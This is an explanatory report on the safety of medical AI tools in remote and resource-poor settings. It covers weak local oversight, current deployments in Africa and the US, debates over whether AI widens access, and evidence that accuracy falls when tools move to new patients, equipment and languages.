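# AI Systems in Remote and Resource-Poor Settings: Safety Where Local Oversight and Expertise Are Thin

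## What thin oversight means and where AI is deployed under it

Some health workers, patients and officials in places with few doctors, engineers or regulators use artificial intelligence (AI) tools for diagnosis, triage, medical advice and decisions about who qualifies for a service. Supporters argue that people there would otherwise get a poor service or none. Critics reply that errors are more likely there and that fewer people are around to notice them. Safety in these places therefore depends largely on whether someone can detect a tool's errors and act on them.

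A photograph in PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) shows Adedeji Christianah, a community health extension worker, using an AI tool while she sees a patient at a primary health centre in Oke-Itunu, in Nigeria's Oyo State. The tool is a toll-free phone line that the health nonprofit PATH and the Canadian social enterprise Viamo are testing in two Nigerian states. A worker calls with a question about diagnosis or treatment and gets an answer from a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. She needs no computer, smartphone or internet connection. She has a three-year diploma and is not a doctor. Few primary care patients in Nigeria see a doctor, according to *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, the registry entry for a separate Nigerian trial. PATH's study summary,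 *CHEWA* (2025), says the phone line is attractive because an LLM can answer when no physician is available, while supervision by a physician takes staff time on every call.

Suppose the patient has a fever, the clinic has run out of malaria tests, and the answer on the phone points to malaria when the illness is pneumonia. The worker may catch the mistake. If she doesn't, the patient goes home with the wrong drug and may recover anyway, go to another clinic, or die. In any of these cases, the worker and the people who run the phone line may never learn of the error.

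### Terms

A resource-poor setting is a place short of the trained staff, equipment, power, connectivity or money that a service needs. *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 44 studies, uses "low-resource settings" only for health care in low- and middle-income countries. The wider definition also covers remote areas of rich countries, where a clinic can have money and electricity but still be unable to hire staff.

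Oversight is thin when few or no people, on site or in the responsible institutions, can detect, report and correct an AI system's errors. This is often the case in poor settings, but a remote clinic may belong to an organisation that checks its software carefully, and a wealthy city hospital may have nobody who does.

The frontline worker is the person who uses the tool with the patient or client, often with less training than a doctor. Many are community health workers, local people with short training who give basic care and refer patients onward. Most of the tools they use are decision support, software that advises the worker but leaves the final decision to them. A system has a human in the loop when a person must accept, change or reject its output before it takes effect. This protects the patient only to the extent that the person can tell good advice from bad. The 21 AI researchers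 and innovators interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) called human review indispensable but described a shortage of local people with the expertise to do it.

Last, the comparator is what people would receive without the tool. An AI X-ray reader that misses one case in ten compares badly with a good radiologist, but it can still be an improvement where nobody would otherwise read the images. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, made this comparison about refugee camps in Chad, where mobile clinics screen Sudanese refugees for tuberculosis. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes him as saying that without radiologists there was no alternative to AI for reading the images. Much of the ethical case for deployment rests on such comparisons, so it matters whether the alternative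 really is nothing. Sands assumes that no radiologist elsewhere could read the images remotely.

### The checks that normally surround a tool

In a well-staffed health system a tool of this kind would meet a series of checks, starting before anyone relies on it.

The first step is validation, which means testing the tool on patients like those it will serve. iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* describes a careful form of this that Uganda's Ministry of Health has piloted in four districts. For four months, software interpreted each fever case in the background while the Village Health Teams, Uganda's community health workers, made their own assessments without seeing its answer, so they could not simply defer to it. The organisers then reported very high agreement between the software and the workers, but published no percentage, sample size or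 case count. Agreement with the workers is weak evidence of accuracy unless someone also knows how often the workers are right, so iAfrica seems premature in treating the accuracy question as settled. In a second phase, lasting three months, the workers see the software's interpretation.

Once the tool is in use, the next safeguard is a user with enough training to notice when its advice doesn't fit the patient. Normally, a colleague who can look at the case independently would also give a second opinion. In the Nigerian trial in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, the LLM gave the second opinion, as a reviewing physician might, while a doctor also saw each patient and stayed in charge. If no doctor is present, as the phone line is meant to allow, the tool takes the place of the person who would otherwise have checked it.

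Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to check a system's accuracy, use and harms after it enters service. It can be as simple as staff reviewing the AI's suggestions each day and reworking the poor ones, as one interviewee in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* described. Incident reporting is a separate channel through which a worker or patient can tell someone with the power to fix the tool that it may have caused harm. A regulator can demand evidence before a product goes on sale and can withdraw it afterwards. Redress means that the person harmed gets an explanation, a remedy or compensation. Al-Ganad and colleagues list the lack of clear policies on AI-related errors as one obstacle to deployment, and without such a policy it is hard to say who owes a harmed patient redress.

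These checks depend on each other. Regulators rely largely on incident reports, and a worker has to notice something odd before she can report it. She is unlikely to notice without either the training to question the tool or a test result to compare with its answer. So a country can have a medical device authority and a complaints procedure that receive almost no reports from clinics.

### Which checks are missing where

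A rural clinic may lack nearly every form of oversight. *Deploying Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Interventions to Community Health Workers* (Hodges, Crissman and colleagues, 2025), a study of projects in Uganda, Rwanda and Nigeria, notes that the community health worker may be a patient's only point of access to care. Such a patient cannot get a second opinion on the spot. The paper also describes gaps in supervision. iAfrica reports similar gaps in the Ugandan pilot, where test supplies ran short, devices underperformed and the network was unreliable.

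Poor connectivity makes AI harder both to use and to monitor. A health worker in Ajiolo, in Nigeria's Kogi State, told TechCity that the clinic is lucky to get a 2G signal and sometimes gets none. A phone without signal can't send its results to anyone who might review them. Voice calls and text messages partly solve the access problem for users, but they may also bring AI advice into clinics that supervisors seldom visit.

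District hospitals are harder to characterise, and practice surely varies. They usually have some doctors and a laboratory, so a competent user and a second opinion are available for at least part of the day. They are more likely to lack specialists and technical expertise. There may be no radiologist, for example, to reread an image that the software has classified as normal. Al-Ganad and colleagues report that low- and middle-income countries are short of staff who can manage and validate AI tools, and that many of these countries rely on paper or fragmented records. With such records, even a diligent hospital would struggle to compare the software's advice with what later happened to the patient.

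Outer Cape Health Services runs a group of clinics at the far end of Cape Cod in Massachusetts. *Outer Cape Health Services clinicians use AI tools in patient care* (Geist, 2026) is an interview with Tyler Jager, a local reporter who had spoken to three of the clinics' providers. Since spring 2025 the clinics have adopted Abridge, which turns recorded appointments into clinical notes, and OpenEvidence, a search tool that answers licensed clinicians' medical questions. A governance committee sets the rules for using AI. Employees who want to use it submit a proposal to IT and compliance staff, who check that it complies with requirements such as the federal patient privacy law. Proposals are approved case by case.

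Unlike most rural clinics in poor countries, these clinics have qualified users and institutional oversight. But they struggle with recruitment, and the providers worried that younger colleagues may not learn to trust their own judgement over the tool's. The vetting Jager describes also seems to be mainly about privacy and compliance, and a tool that passes a privacy review can still give wrong answers.

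Some rural patients use AI without a clinician. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, people in underserved rural communities in the United States send ChatGPT an average of nearly 600,000 messages about health care every week. No frontline worker is involved in these conversations, and the checks on them are mostly whatever OpenAI runs itself.

### How large the shortage is

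Sub-Saharan Africa is short of about 5.6 million health workers, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). Gates (2026), in *Expanding access to health care through AI*, rounds the shortfall to nearly 6 million and adds that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends about four. Neither source gives the year of its data, and both announce a programme that the shortage justifies, but nobody seriously disputes that the shortage is severe.

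Gates writes that Rwanda would need 180 years to close the gap at the current pace. The day after the announcement, Cullinan reported that Rwanda had set out two years earlier to quadruple its health workforce in four years and had almost done so. These claims are hard to reconcile if they describe the same workforce. Perhaps one includes trainees or relies on an old baseline. The ratio also evidently leaves out community health workers, because Rwanda has more than 60,000 of them for roughly 14 million people, and they alone come to about four per 1,000. The shortage is therefore mainly of people with longer training, who could supervise the others and question an AI tool's advice.

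### What is in use now

The best count of AI in community health work is a mapping by Miller (2025), part of a review with colleagues at Georgetown University and the Community Health Impact Coalition. The April 2026 version lists 38 programmes in low- and middle-income countries, including 23 in sub-Saharan Africa and 14 in South Asia. India (8) and Kenya (6) have the most. Twenty-two programmes use LLMs or other generative AI, and nine use computer vision, for instance to interpret ultrasound or scan malaria slides.

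Most of these programmes are small. Miller classes 26 as active pilots, seven as scaling up, and only one, Afya-Tek in Tanzania, as national. An earlier version listed more as scaling up, but Miller moved 12 down to pilots after comparing what they reported about themselves with where they demonstrably worked. Often a programme worked in only one district, or had money to expand but had not done so. Only one programme, safe+natal, had results from a randomised trial of its AI component. Eleven had any peer-reviewed evidence, and for 15 of the 22 programmes with generative AI, the only evidence was reports from the organisations themselves. Eight programmes had trials under way. The mapping covers only community health worker programmes, so it leaves out AI in hospitals and in clinics with more highly trained staff.

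It also gives little sense of volume, and some services are large. Jacaranda Health, which supports maternal care in Kenya, runs a free text-message service called PROMPTS for women who attend public clinics in 24 counties. WXXI News' *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the service receives 15,000 questions a day. Nurses once answered each question by hand. AI now interprets and sorts the messages, and it flags about 7% as possibly urgent, which would be around 1,000 a day. Those go straight to a nurse, who can read the woman's earlier questions and call her. This gives women a second opinion that many clinics can't offer, but a dangerous message that the software fails to flag won't reach a nurse this way. Tuberculosis screening is another large use. Sands told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the Global Fund had put $170 million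 into AI-based screening over four years.

At the same meeting, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI launched Horizon1000. OpenAI describes it as a pilot with $50 million in funding, technology and technical support that aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. It will start in Rwanda, followed by Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. The total is $50,000 per clinic, an unstated part of which is technology rather than cash. The tools are meant to help health workers navigate clinical guidelines and to reduce paperwork, and Gates writes that they will support workers, not replace them. Neither OpenAI nor Gates explains in the announcements who will check the tools' answers or how a clinic would report an error. OpenAI promises to learn openly and to judge success by improvements in care.

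Progress since then is hard to make out. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a July article from the Kigali newspaper *The New Times* prompted by a visit from Gates, still describes what the initiative plans to do and gives no number of clinics reached. The Gates Foundation's *eFiche Limited* (2025) lists a related grant of $2.2 million over three years to a Kigali company for AI in Rwandan primary care, partly to produce evidence others can learn from, but the entry predates Horizon1000 and does not mention it. What happens after 2028 is also a fair worry. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that the launch came about a year after the United States shut down its aid agency, USAID, and Al-Ganad and colleagues find that many AI pilots struggle once outside funding stops.

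Gates expects AI to spread faster in poorer countries' health systems than in rich ones because the need is greater and governments are keen. Sands also expects faster adoption, and Cullinan reports that one of his reasons is that richer economies regulate more. Sands meant this as an advantage, but it also means that poorer countries lack a check on these systems.

### The kinds of evidence

People offer very different kinds of evidence on whether patients are safer or less safe as a result. Some of it is argument, which can show what follows if certain facts hold but not whether they do. Controlled tests use prepared cases to measure the ability of a tool, or of the staff who check it, under conditions that a clinic may never reproduce. Field studies follow a tool in daily use, while record audits search patient notes for errors and can find only what somebody wrote down. Trials compare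 patients or consultations with and without the tool, so they come closest to measuring its effect, at least for the places and outcomes they cover. Surveys and interviews collect what people say about their own practice. A case report can establish that a failure happened, but not how often such failures occur. Most of this evidence comes from health care, and a finding about nurses and X-rays may not apply to an office that decides who receives benefits.

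## The argument that AI widens access

Supporters of AI in places with few doctors mostly rely on one argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Many people get poor health care or none.
2. AI tools are cheap and work better than what these people have now.
3. Delay in adopting them therefore costs lives.
4. So regulators should judge a tool against the care people actually get, and not against a specialist they will never see.

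The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advocates faster adoption of AI by governments, makes this case in *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026). It starts from an estimate that 8 million people a year die in low- and middle-income countries of conditions that timely, good care could have treated. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people. The institute puts the potential need at over 5,000, which is what Kenya would have at the average rate of the mostly rich OECD countries. It argues that training alone can't close gaps like these within a generation.

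The institute argues that regulators examine the risks of a new tool closely but pay little attention to the risks of carrying on without it. People blame governments for visible harm from something they did, but seldom for the patients who die waiting for a diagnosis. Doctors consider both kinds of risk when they give chemotherapy, which is toxic, because untreated cancer is worse. The institute therefore wants regulators to ask how much a tool would improve on current practice and how much risk it would add. It also wants lighter scrutiny for appointment software than for a system that diagnoses patients on its own. It still wants independent regulators to keep checking safety and bias after a tool enters use.

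Others put the point more strongly. In *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, Vota (2025) writes that withholding generative AI from health systems in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) will soon be as indefensible as withholding any other life-saving treatment, provided the AI demonstrably outperforms the available alternatives. In *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue on human rights grounds that if AI can bring good care to many more people at reasonable cost, governments have a duty not to restrict it needlessly and may have a duty to pay for it.

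### When the rules require an expert

One legal argument from South African bioethics scholarship is that requiring a human in the loop can deny patients any benefit from AI where medical experts are scarce. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for trained and competent people to oversee high-risk systems, with the power to disregard or reverse an output. Under a 2021 UNESCO recommendation, people should make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. In medicine, only a medical expert can do this properly, but a rural clinic often wants the tool because it has no such expert. If a regulator applies the rule strictly, the clinic can't use the tool.

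The proposed solution is to move the duty of oversight from the clinic to the state. The state would test and certify each tool before anyone used it, and the law would give a remedy to people a tool harmed. The legal basis would be the human right to share in the benefits of science, which covers both access to a technology and its safety.

The argument identifies a real problem, but its remedy solves only part of it. A certifier can establish that a tool is right nine times in ten but can't spot the tenth case, as a doctor looking at the patient might. The remedy also needs a regulator with staff who can test AI, and countries short of doctors are often short of such staff too. But a rule that makes an untrained worker approve every answer may protect nobody. Chris Zielinski, a reader of Vota's essay, wrote that a person trained in using AI must always manage it, then asked what staff time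 anyone saves if a physician has to be there.

A milder version of the problem exists in rich countries. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* warns that uniform reporting and audit standards could shut out American clinics that serve poor and rural patients, because those clinics lack informatics staff. It recommends keeping clinician review but easing the administrative requirements, for example by phasing in audits or sharing resources. That is sensible for a clinic that has clinicians but no IT department, but it doesn't help a health post that has no clinician to do the review.

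### What people would get without the tool

The first premise is true, but "poor care or none" covers two different situations. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, cite an estimate of 8.6 million deaths a year associated with inadequate access to good care in 137 low- and middle-income countries. Most of these deaths are among people who sought care but received poor care. Two of the four authors work for the Gates Foundation and all four see promise in AI, so their reading is not hostile to it.

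Most of those patients, then, saw a nurse or another frontline worker who missed something, so the argument that anything is better than nothing does not apply to them. A tool has to do better than that worker or help the worker do better. It may well be able to, since decision support is meant to prevent mistakes such as missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions.

Medical AI isn't always better than no care at all. Prince and colleagues, who favour medical AI, accept that poor care can be worse than none, because a wrong diagnosis leads to wrong treatment. A parent with a feverish child and no clinic nearby might have set out for the district hospital, but she stays at home if a phone service wrongly classes the fever as minor.

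Supporters' examples don't always fit the comparison they have in mind. The Tony Blair Institute cites a San Diego hospital algorithm that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reduced deaths in hospital by 17%. It also cites a mental health chatbot with more than 14 million users in 35 countries. The institute writes that both technologies reached people whom the existing system could not, but the San Diego patients were already in hospital, with staff to respond to the alarm. The chatbot fits the description better, though the institute's source for it is the company's own website. Vota's main evidence is a Microsoft system that he describes as four times as accurate as physicians. That is the wrong comparison for his argument, which is about places without physicians.

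A tool can also displace care that people were already getting. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* treats this mainly as a danger for rich countries, where AI might replace an established, well-functioning elderly care workforce. It can also happen in the poorly served parts of a rich country. In California, the company Akido Labs sends street teams to homeless encampments that doctors seldom visit, as KALW's *Can AI help treat Bay Area's unhoused population?* (2026) describes. A team member interviews the patient while software called Scope AI listens and suggests questions, diagnoses and prescriptions, and a doctor reviews the report afterwards. But Los Angeles also has USC Street Medicine, whose director, Brett Feldman, told LAist that he agrees with critics who say homeless patients need a human provider. For patients his service would have reached, Akido's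 approach should be compared with the care that service provides.

A made-up example shows how much displacement can matter. Suppose 1,000 people in a district get pneumonia in a year. A nurse sees 600 of them and treats 80% correctly, and the other 400 see nobody. An AI phone service gets the treatment right 60% of the time. If the nurse stays and the service reaches all the others, the number treated correctly rises from 480 to 720. If the district instead drops the nurse to save money, her 600 patients use the phone service, and so do the 100 others who have phones. The district can report that it serves 700 people rather than 600, but only 420 get the right treatment.

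### Diagnosis without treatment

A correct answer is of little use if nobody can act on it. *Artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems in low- and middle-income countries* asks whether a tool should advise inserting a breathing tube when no one on the ambulance knows how, or when the hospital has no intensive care bed. In *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI*, McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues (2025) give the example of sepsis, which a system could predict perfectly without saving anyone in a hospital that lacks antibiotics, fluids and monitors. The San Diego result may therefore not carry over to such a hospital, even if the software performs as well there.

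The strength of this objection depends on the disease. It is weak for tuberculosis, which has a standard drug treatment, if the screening programme also supplies the drugs. According to *Structural Barriers and the Future of AI in Global Health*, several X-ray readers recommended by the WHO now meet the accuracy targets for deciding who needs further testing. The objection is much stronger for cancers that need surgery or radiotherapy. A diagnosis may still help a family plan, or justify a long journey to a hospital that can treat the patient, but these benefits are smaller than those in the original argument.

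### Building the health system first

McCoy and colleagues take the point about treatment much further. They draw on Paul Farmer, a physician and anthropologist who worked in Haiti and Rwanda and held that good care depends on staff, stuff, space, systems and support. "Stuff" means medicines and equipment, and "support" covers things like food, transport and lost wages. They argue that AI can't be deployed effectively or ethically where these are missing, and that spending on AI in such places diverts money from providing them. More than half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and the price of one month's cloud computing could buy essential medicines. A country that invests in clinics and supply chains will also still have them if AI turns out to be a disappointment.

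This also casts doubt on the claim that the tools are cheap. Software may cost little per patient, but Brey and colleagues write that a tool fit for wide use usually also needs investment in data, integration and monitoring. A cheap version of a tool may therefore not be safe.

Prince and colleagues reply that governments don't have to choose between infrastructure and AI. They argue that governments should use every cost-effective means of improving health, and that remote diagnosis may be affordable where a new hospital isn't. They concede that AI shouldn't come before safe food and water, and that they expect much of their analysis to apply to high-income countries.

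McCoy and colleagues also make concessions, but theirs are hard to reconcile with their main thesis. They say that they aren't calling for a halt and that no single threshold of readiness applies everywhere. Yet they also say that AI should enter strategic discussions only once a health system has lasting capacity in all five areas, and that most systems are far from ready. On a strict reading, a tuberculosis programme with drugs in stock would have to wait for better roads and food security before it could use AI to read X-rays, which seems too demanding.

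Their point about money is harder to answer, and much of it depends on who is paying. A health ministry that buys AI out of its own budget could have hired nurses instead, whereas turning down a technology company's donated software wouldn't free up money for nurses, though staff still have to spend time learning to use it. *Are global health commitments relevant in low-income countries?* adds that many of the poorest countries now face falling aid and rising debt while international forums promote AI as a priority. One of McCoy and colleagues' own proposals would meet the concern without a ban. For every dollar that funders spend on the technology, they would also put a proportional sum into the health system that has to use it.

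### What delay costs and who bears the errors

The Tony Blair Institute multiplies its 8 million deaths a year by 25 years and arrives at more than 200 million, which is the toll of all treatable illness. The net loss of life from delaying a particular tool is the share of those deaths it would have prevented, minus any it would have caused. Nobody can calculate that without knowing how well the tool performs in use, so the third premise depends entirely on the second. The institute's better argument is that delay doesn't keep AI out. Patients consult consumer chatbots anyway, some clinicians use unapproved tools, and a government that waits has less influence over how they use them.

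The institute's account of blame is less convincing where oversight is thin. It assumes that people see the harm from a new technology and overlook the harm from existing care. In a clinic with no second opinion and no records to check, both kinds of harm go unseen. The institute's scoring method rates a tool as riskier if people are less likely to detect an error before it hurts someone. A shortage of doctors therefore raises both the tool's benefit score and its risk score, and either could outweigh the other. The institute recognises that risk and benefit both depend on the setting, but it mainly discusses the benefit when it considers the places with the fewest staff.

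The errors harm patients first, then frontline workers, because they usually remain accountable for the decision. Brey and colleagues warn that introducing AI without training and supervision can shift liability onto these workers. Workers can also be blamed for overruling the tool. Vota cites an experiment in which people judged radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. A cautious worker may therefore follow the tool even when she doubts it.

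A stricter standard of proof for AI than for doctors may also make up for patients' weaker redress. A patient can, at least in principle, hold a doctor responsible for a mistake, but responsibility for software may be split between its maker, the funder, the ministry and the clinic. If it is, the institute is wrong to attribute the stricter standard only to prejudice against new things.

Consent is also a problem, because a patient with no other source of care can agree to an AI consultation but has no alternative to choose. Rumman Chowdhury, whose nonprofit has found problems in well-meant projects, warns in remarks published by the Berkman Klein Center (2025) that "AI for Good" schemes can turn poorly resourced communities into test grounds for unproven technology. Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician, say much the same about homeless patients in the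 article that LAist quotes. The University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026) uses the example of Babylon Health, a digital health company that collapsed, to argue that people whose care depends on such a system have no standing to govern it. It adds that a state too weak to regulate the company in effect lets the company govern.

These objections are strongest against untested tools. If a government has good evidence that a tool works in clinics like its own, using it there is no longer an experiment. Patients would still have little say in how it is run, though.

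### One safety standard or two

The Tony Blair Institute uses "double standard" to mean that regulators treat new tools differently from old practices. Critics see a different double standard when a poor country accepts a tool because its patients have nothing else, though a rich country has rejected the same tool for missing too many cases.

The disagreement is older than AI. *Quality of care* discusses whether a doctor in a remote African village should follow the same fever guidelines as a North American medical centre, and notes that some people find less effective care acceptable when the alternative is no care.

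The best argument for a single standard is about incentives. If a new tool is judged against the care people get now, the bar is lower where a government's clinics are worse. Officials who have neglected a region can then approve a weak tool for it and report an improvement.

The institute denies that it wants different safety standards for different countries. It says a tool must safely improve on existing care everywhere, and only the facts differ from place to place. Prince and colleagues also reject a lower goal for poorer countries, because they believe the right to health is the same for everyone, but they allow governments to approach the goal at different speeds. They would accept slight losses of quality where many more people gain access to care that is good enough. On this view, holding a rural clinic to the error rate of a teaching hospital bans the tool and leaves the patient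 with care that meets no standard.

Both sides can therefore say they want one standard, because one side means the same rule and the other means the same error rate. In *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, Kempt, Freyer and Nagel (2022) look for a middle position on explainability, the extent to which anyone can say why a system gave its answer. They recognise the temptation to relax the requirement so that people get at least some care, and they defend a standard that is local and relative but still ambitious.

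A comparative test is easier to defend if it includes a minimum standard and a review date. The minimum standard would exclude any tool that does more harm than good to an identifiable group, whatever its average effect. The review date would ensure that the test becomes stricter as local care improves. Without it, a stopgap could become permanent, and poor regions could be left with software while rich regions have doctors. *AI-DSS in healthcare and their power over health-insecure collectives* makes the related argument that better-off communities should meet the immediate need and also help poorer ones become independent in health care.

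### Three claims about access

"AI widens access" can mean that more people get a service, that people's health improves on average, or that the gap between rich and poor shrinks. Supporters often switch between these meanings, but each needs its own evidence.

Reach is the easiest part of the argument to show. Rennie Naidoo, a professor of information systems, writes in allAfrica that a South African tuberculosis programme using AI-assisted X-rays had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by December 2024. Showing that AI widened access also requires estimating how many of those people would have had an X-ray or a sputum test anyway, and how much of the increase in testing came from the vans and staff rather than from the AI.

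Showing that a tool improves health on average requires comparing similar patients with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial under ordinary clinic conditions. The comparison should measure recovery or survival, or at least correct treatment, and not just agreement with an expert. Brey and colleagues would also count longer consultations and needless referrals, since a tool can improve diagnostic scores and still slow a clinic down. Trials in Kenya and Nigeria have begun to provide such evidence.

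The most ambitious claim is that AI narrows the gap in care between poor and rich areas, and better averages don't establish this. Suppose the share of patients treated correctly rises from 48% to 54% in a poor district and from 80% to 90% in the capital. Both places have improved, but the gap has grown from 32 points to 36. This could easily happen if the best-equipped hospitals adopt AI first or benefit more from it.

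A tool can also widen the gap by working less well for people who are already worse off. Naidoo describes an American algorithm that used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. Because less had been spent on Black patients with comparable needs, it gave them lower risk scores, and they were less likely to get extra care. Patients in rural South Africa with incomplete records could likewise appear healthier than they are. Prince and colleagues accept that a better average is not enough if the people left worse off come mostly from disadvantaged groups, though they wouldn't reject a tool just because some groups gain less than others.

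To test the claim about the gap, researchers would need health outcomes for rich and poor patients over the same period, broken down by region, language and sex. A study confined to rural clinics can't provide this because it has no data on how AI affected patients in the capital.

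## Why errors may be more frequent and harder to correct

The argument for access depends on a tool working about as well in a rural clinic as it did where its makers tested it. Critics doubt that it does, and doubt that anyone in the clinic would notice if it didn't. Measurements support much of what they say about accuracy, though few were taken in the poorest places. Their claim that errors would go uncorrected is based mostly on reasoning, not measurements.

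### Different patients, machines and languages

An AI system learns patterns from one set of patients and records. It may do worse when the data it is used on are different, a difference researchers call distribution shift. For example, a new scanner can change the images, or the patients may be younger or have other diseases. *From theoretical models to practical deployment* (Krones, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reports that 72% of recent clinical machine-learning studies did not test the model at more than one site, so developers often can't tell a buyer how well it will work elsewhere.

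AI tools usually perform worse when tested at sites other than those where they were developed. A common measure of performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. A perfect tool scores 1 and guesswork scores 0.5. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter had a drop in AUC of at least 0.1.

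Some drops in performance are much larger. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* describes a commercial system for reading cervical samples. Its maker claimed a specificity of at least 63.5%, meaning it would clear at least that share of healthy women. In an independent test its specificity was 12%, so it would have flagged 88 of every 100 healthy women. This was partly because the test used different scanners, sample preparation and stains.

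Models can also lose accuracy when they move between rich countries. A Taiwanese model found 92.1% of small pancreatic tumours in Taiwan but only 63.1% in an American group, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*. But Krones and colleagues mention a model for diabetic eye disease, developed in Singapore, that stayed accurate in Zambia, and *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* finds that the decline in poorer countries is consistent but often small.

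Poor and remote places are at greater risk of errors mainly because most training data come from well-equipped hospitals elsewhere, whose patients differ in age, among other things. *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs* cites a model whose sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) fell by up to 33% in younger people, probably because the training data contained too few of them. Such a drop could affect a large share of patients in a country with a young population.

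In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) tested a British model at two Vietnamese hospitals. The model used vital signs and blood tests to identify likely COVID-19 patients. The Vietnamese registry lacked some of these measurements, so the researchers had to retrain the model without them, which lowered its AUC by 5–10% even in Britain. The reduced model's AUC was 0.76–0.82 at the British hospitals but only 0.58 and 0.52 at the Vietnamese ones, where it flagged about 85% of the patients who didn't have COVID-19. Estimating the missing measurements barely helped. Retraining on local patients raised the AUCs to about 0.71 and 0.65.

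The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a country's income. Both Vietnamese hospitals treated only infectious diseases and took the most severe cases, so their patients without COVID-19 probably had other infections that looked similar. The model might have failed at a British infectious-disease hospital too.

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) pooled 171 studies of AI already in clinical use. In the country or city where the tool was developed, AI was right 82.9% of the time and practitioners 77.3%. Elsewhere, AI scored 74.1% and practitioners 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, since a tool that matches clinicians could help where there are few of them. But no study came from a low-income country, and only about 5% of the patient groups came from lower-middle-income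 ones. In those groups, practitioners scored 82.2% and AI 76.7%. This gap was not statistically significant either, but with so few studies, that is weak evidence that the two are equally accurate.

Language is another source of shift. Most LLMs learn mainly from English text from rich countries, and researchers test them mainly in English, according to *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026). *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) reports that LLMs do worse in languages with little digital text, which are most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. A health worker who describes a child's breathing in one of these languages may get a less reliable answer than a colleague who asks in English, without either of them being able to tell.

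### The same accuracy, less reliable answers

A tool can keep its accuracy in a new place and still mislead people there. Suppose a hospital uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The tool correctly flags 90 of those 100 but also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of the positive results are true.

Now a mobile clinic uses the same tool on 1,000 villagers, of whom 10 have the disease. It flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 others. Only 9 of the 108 positive results, about 8%, are true.

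High prevalence instead makes negative results less reliable. About 75% of the patients at one of the Vietnamese hospitals had COVID-19. If 750 of 1,000 patients are ill, this tool misses 75 of them and clears 225 of the 250 healthy ones, so a quarter of the people it clears are ill. A worker who has heard only that the tool is "90% accurate" cannot tell how far to trust a particular result.

Programmes can adjust the operating threshold, the score above which the tool classifies a case as positive. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and someone has to know the local prevalence to choose it well. The 90% may also be too high. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that developers' test sets may contain too many obvious cases and unusually good images, which would inflate the reported accuracy.

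### Advice that assumes a better hospital

Even with the right diagnosis, a tool can recommend the wrong treatment. *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (Price, 2019), a legal article about American medicine, uses the term "contextual bias" for errors that arise when a system moves from the setting it was built for to one with different patients or resources. These errors can occur even if the hospital that supplied the data treated every patient impeccably.

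The best treatment for a patient, unlike the correct diagnosis, depends on who is there to give it. Price's simplest example is chemotherapy. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York, a powerful drug combination with potentially fatal side effects may be the right choice because specialist nurses can step in when something goes wrong. A community hospital without such nurses may do better with a milder treatment. A system trained only on the cancer centre's records would have no examples of patients treated without those nurses.

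In his other main example, a surgeon starts a routine operation to remove an inflamed gallbladder and finds what looks like cancer. An expert with the right instruments may be able to remove the cancer on the spot and give the patient the best chance of survival. A less experienced surgeon could tear the gallbladder and spread the cancer through the abdomen, so stopping and sending the patient elsewhere is often safer. AI that has learned only from expert surgeons could easily recommend going ahead.

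Price thinks advice that a clinic can follow, but not safely, is more dangerous than a recommendation for something the clinic doesn't have. The worker can see that the advice is useless if the software suggests a drug that nobody stocks, but nothing looks wrong when it suggests something the clinic can't do safely. Alami, Rivard and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, add a case in between, where the treatment is available but the patient can't afford it.

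Price accepts that all medicine has this problem, since doctors also train in big hospitals and then work in small ones, but he points out that doctors can adapt. A doctor who consults a reference book can read the reasons for a recommended treatment and choose another, whereas an opaque system gives her no reasons to assess. He also warns against trying to solve the problem by training a model only in rural Indian clinics. Such a model would suit rural India, but it would have learned from less experienced practitioners with fewer tools.

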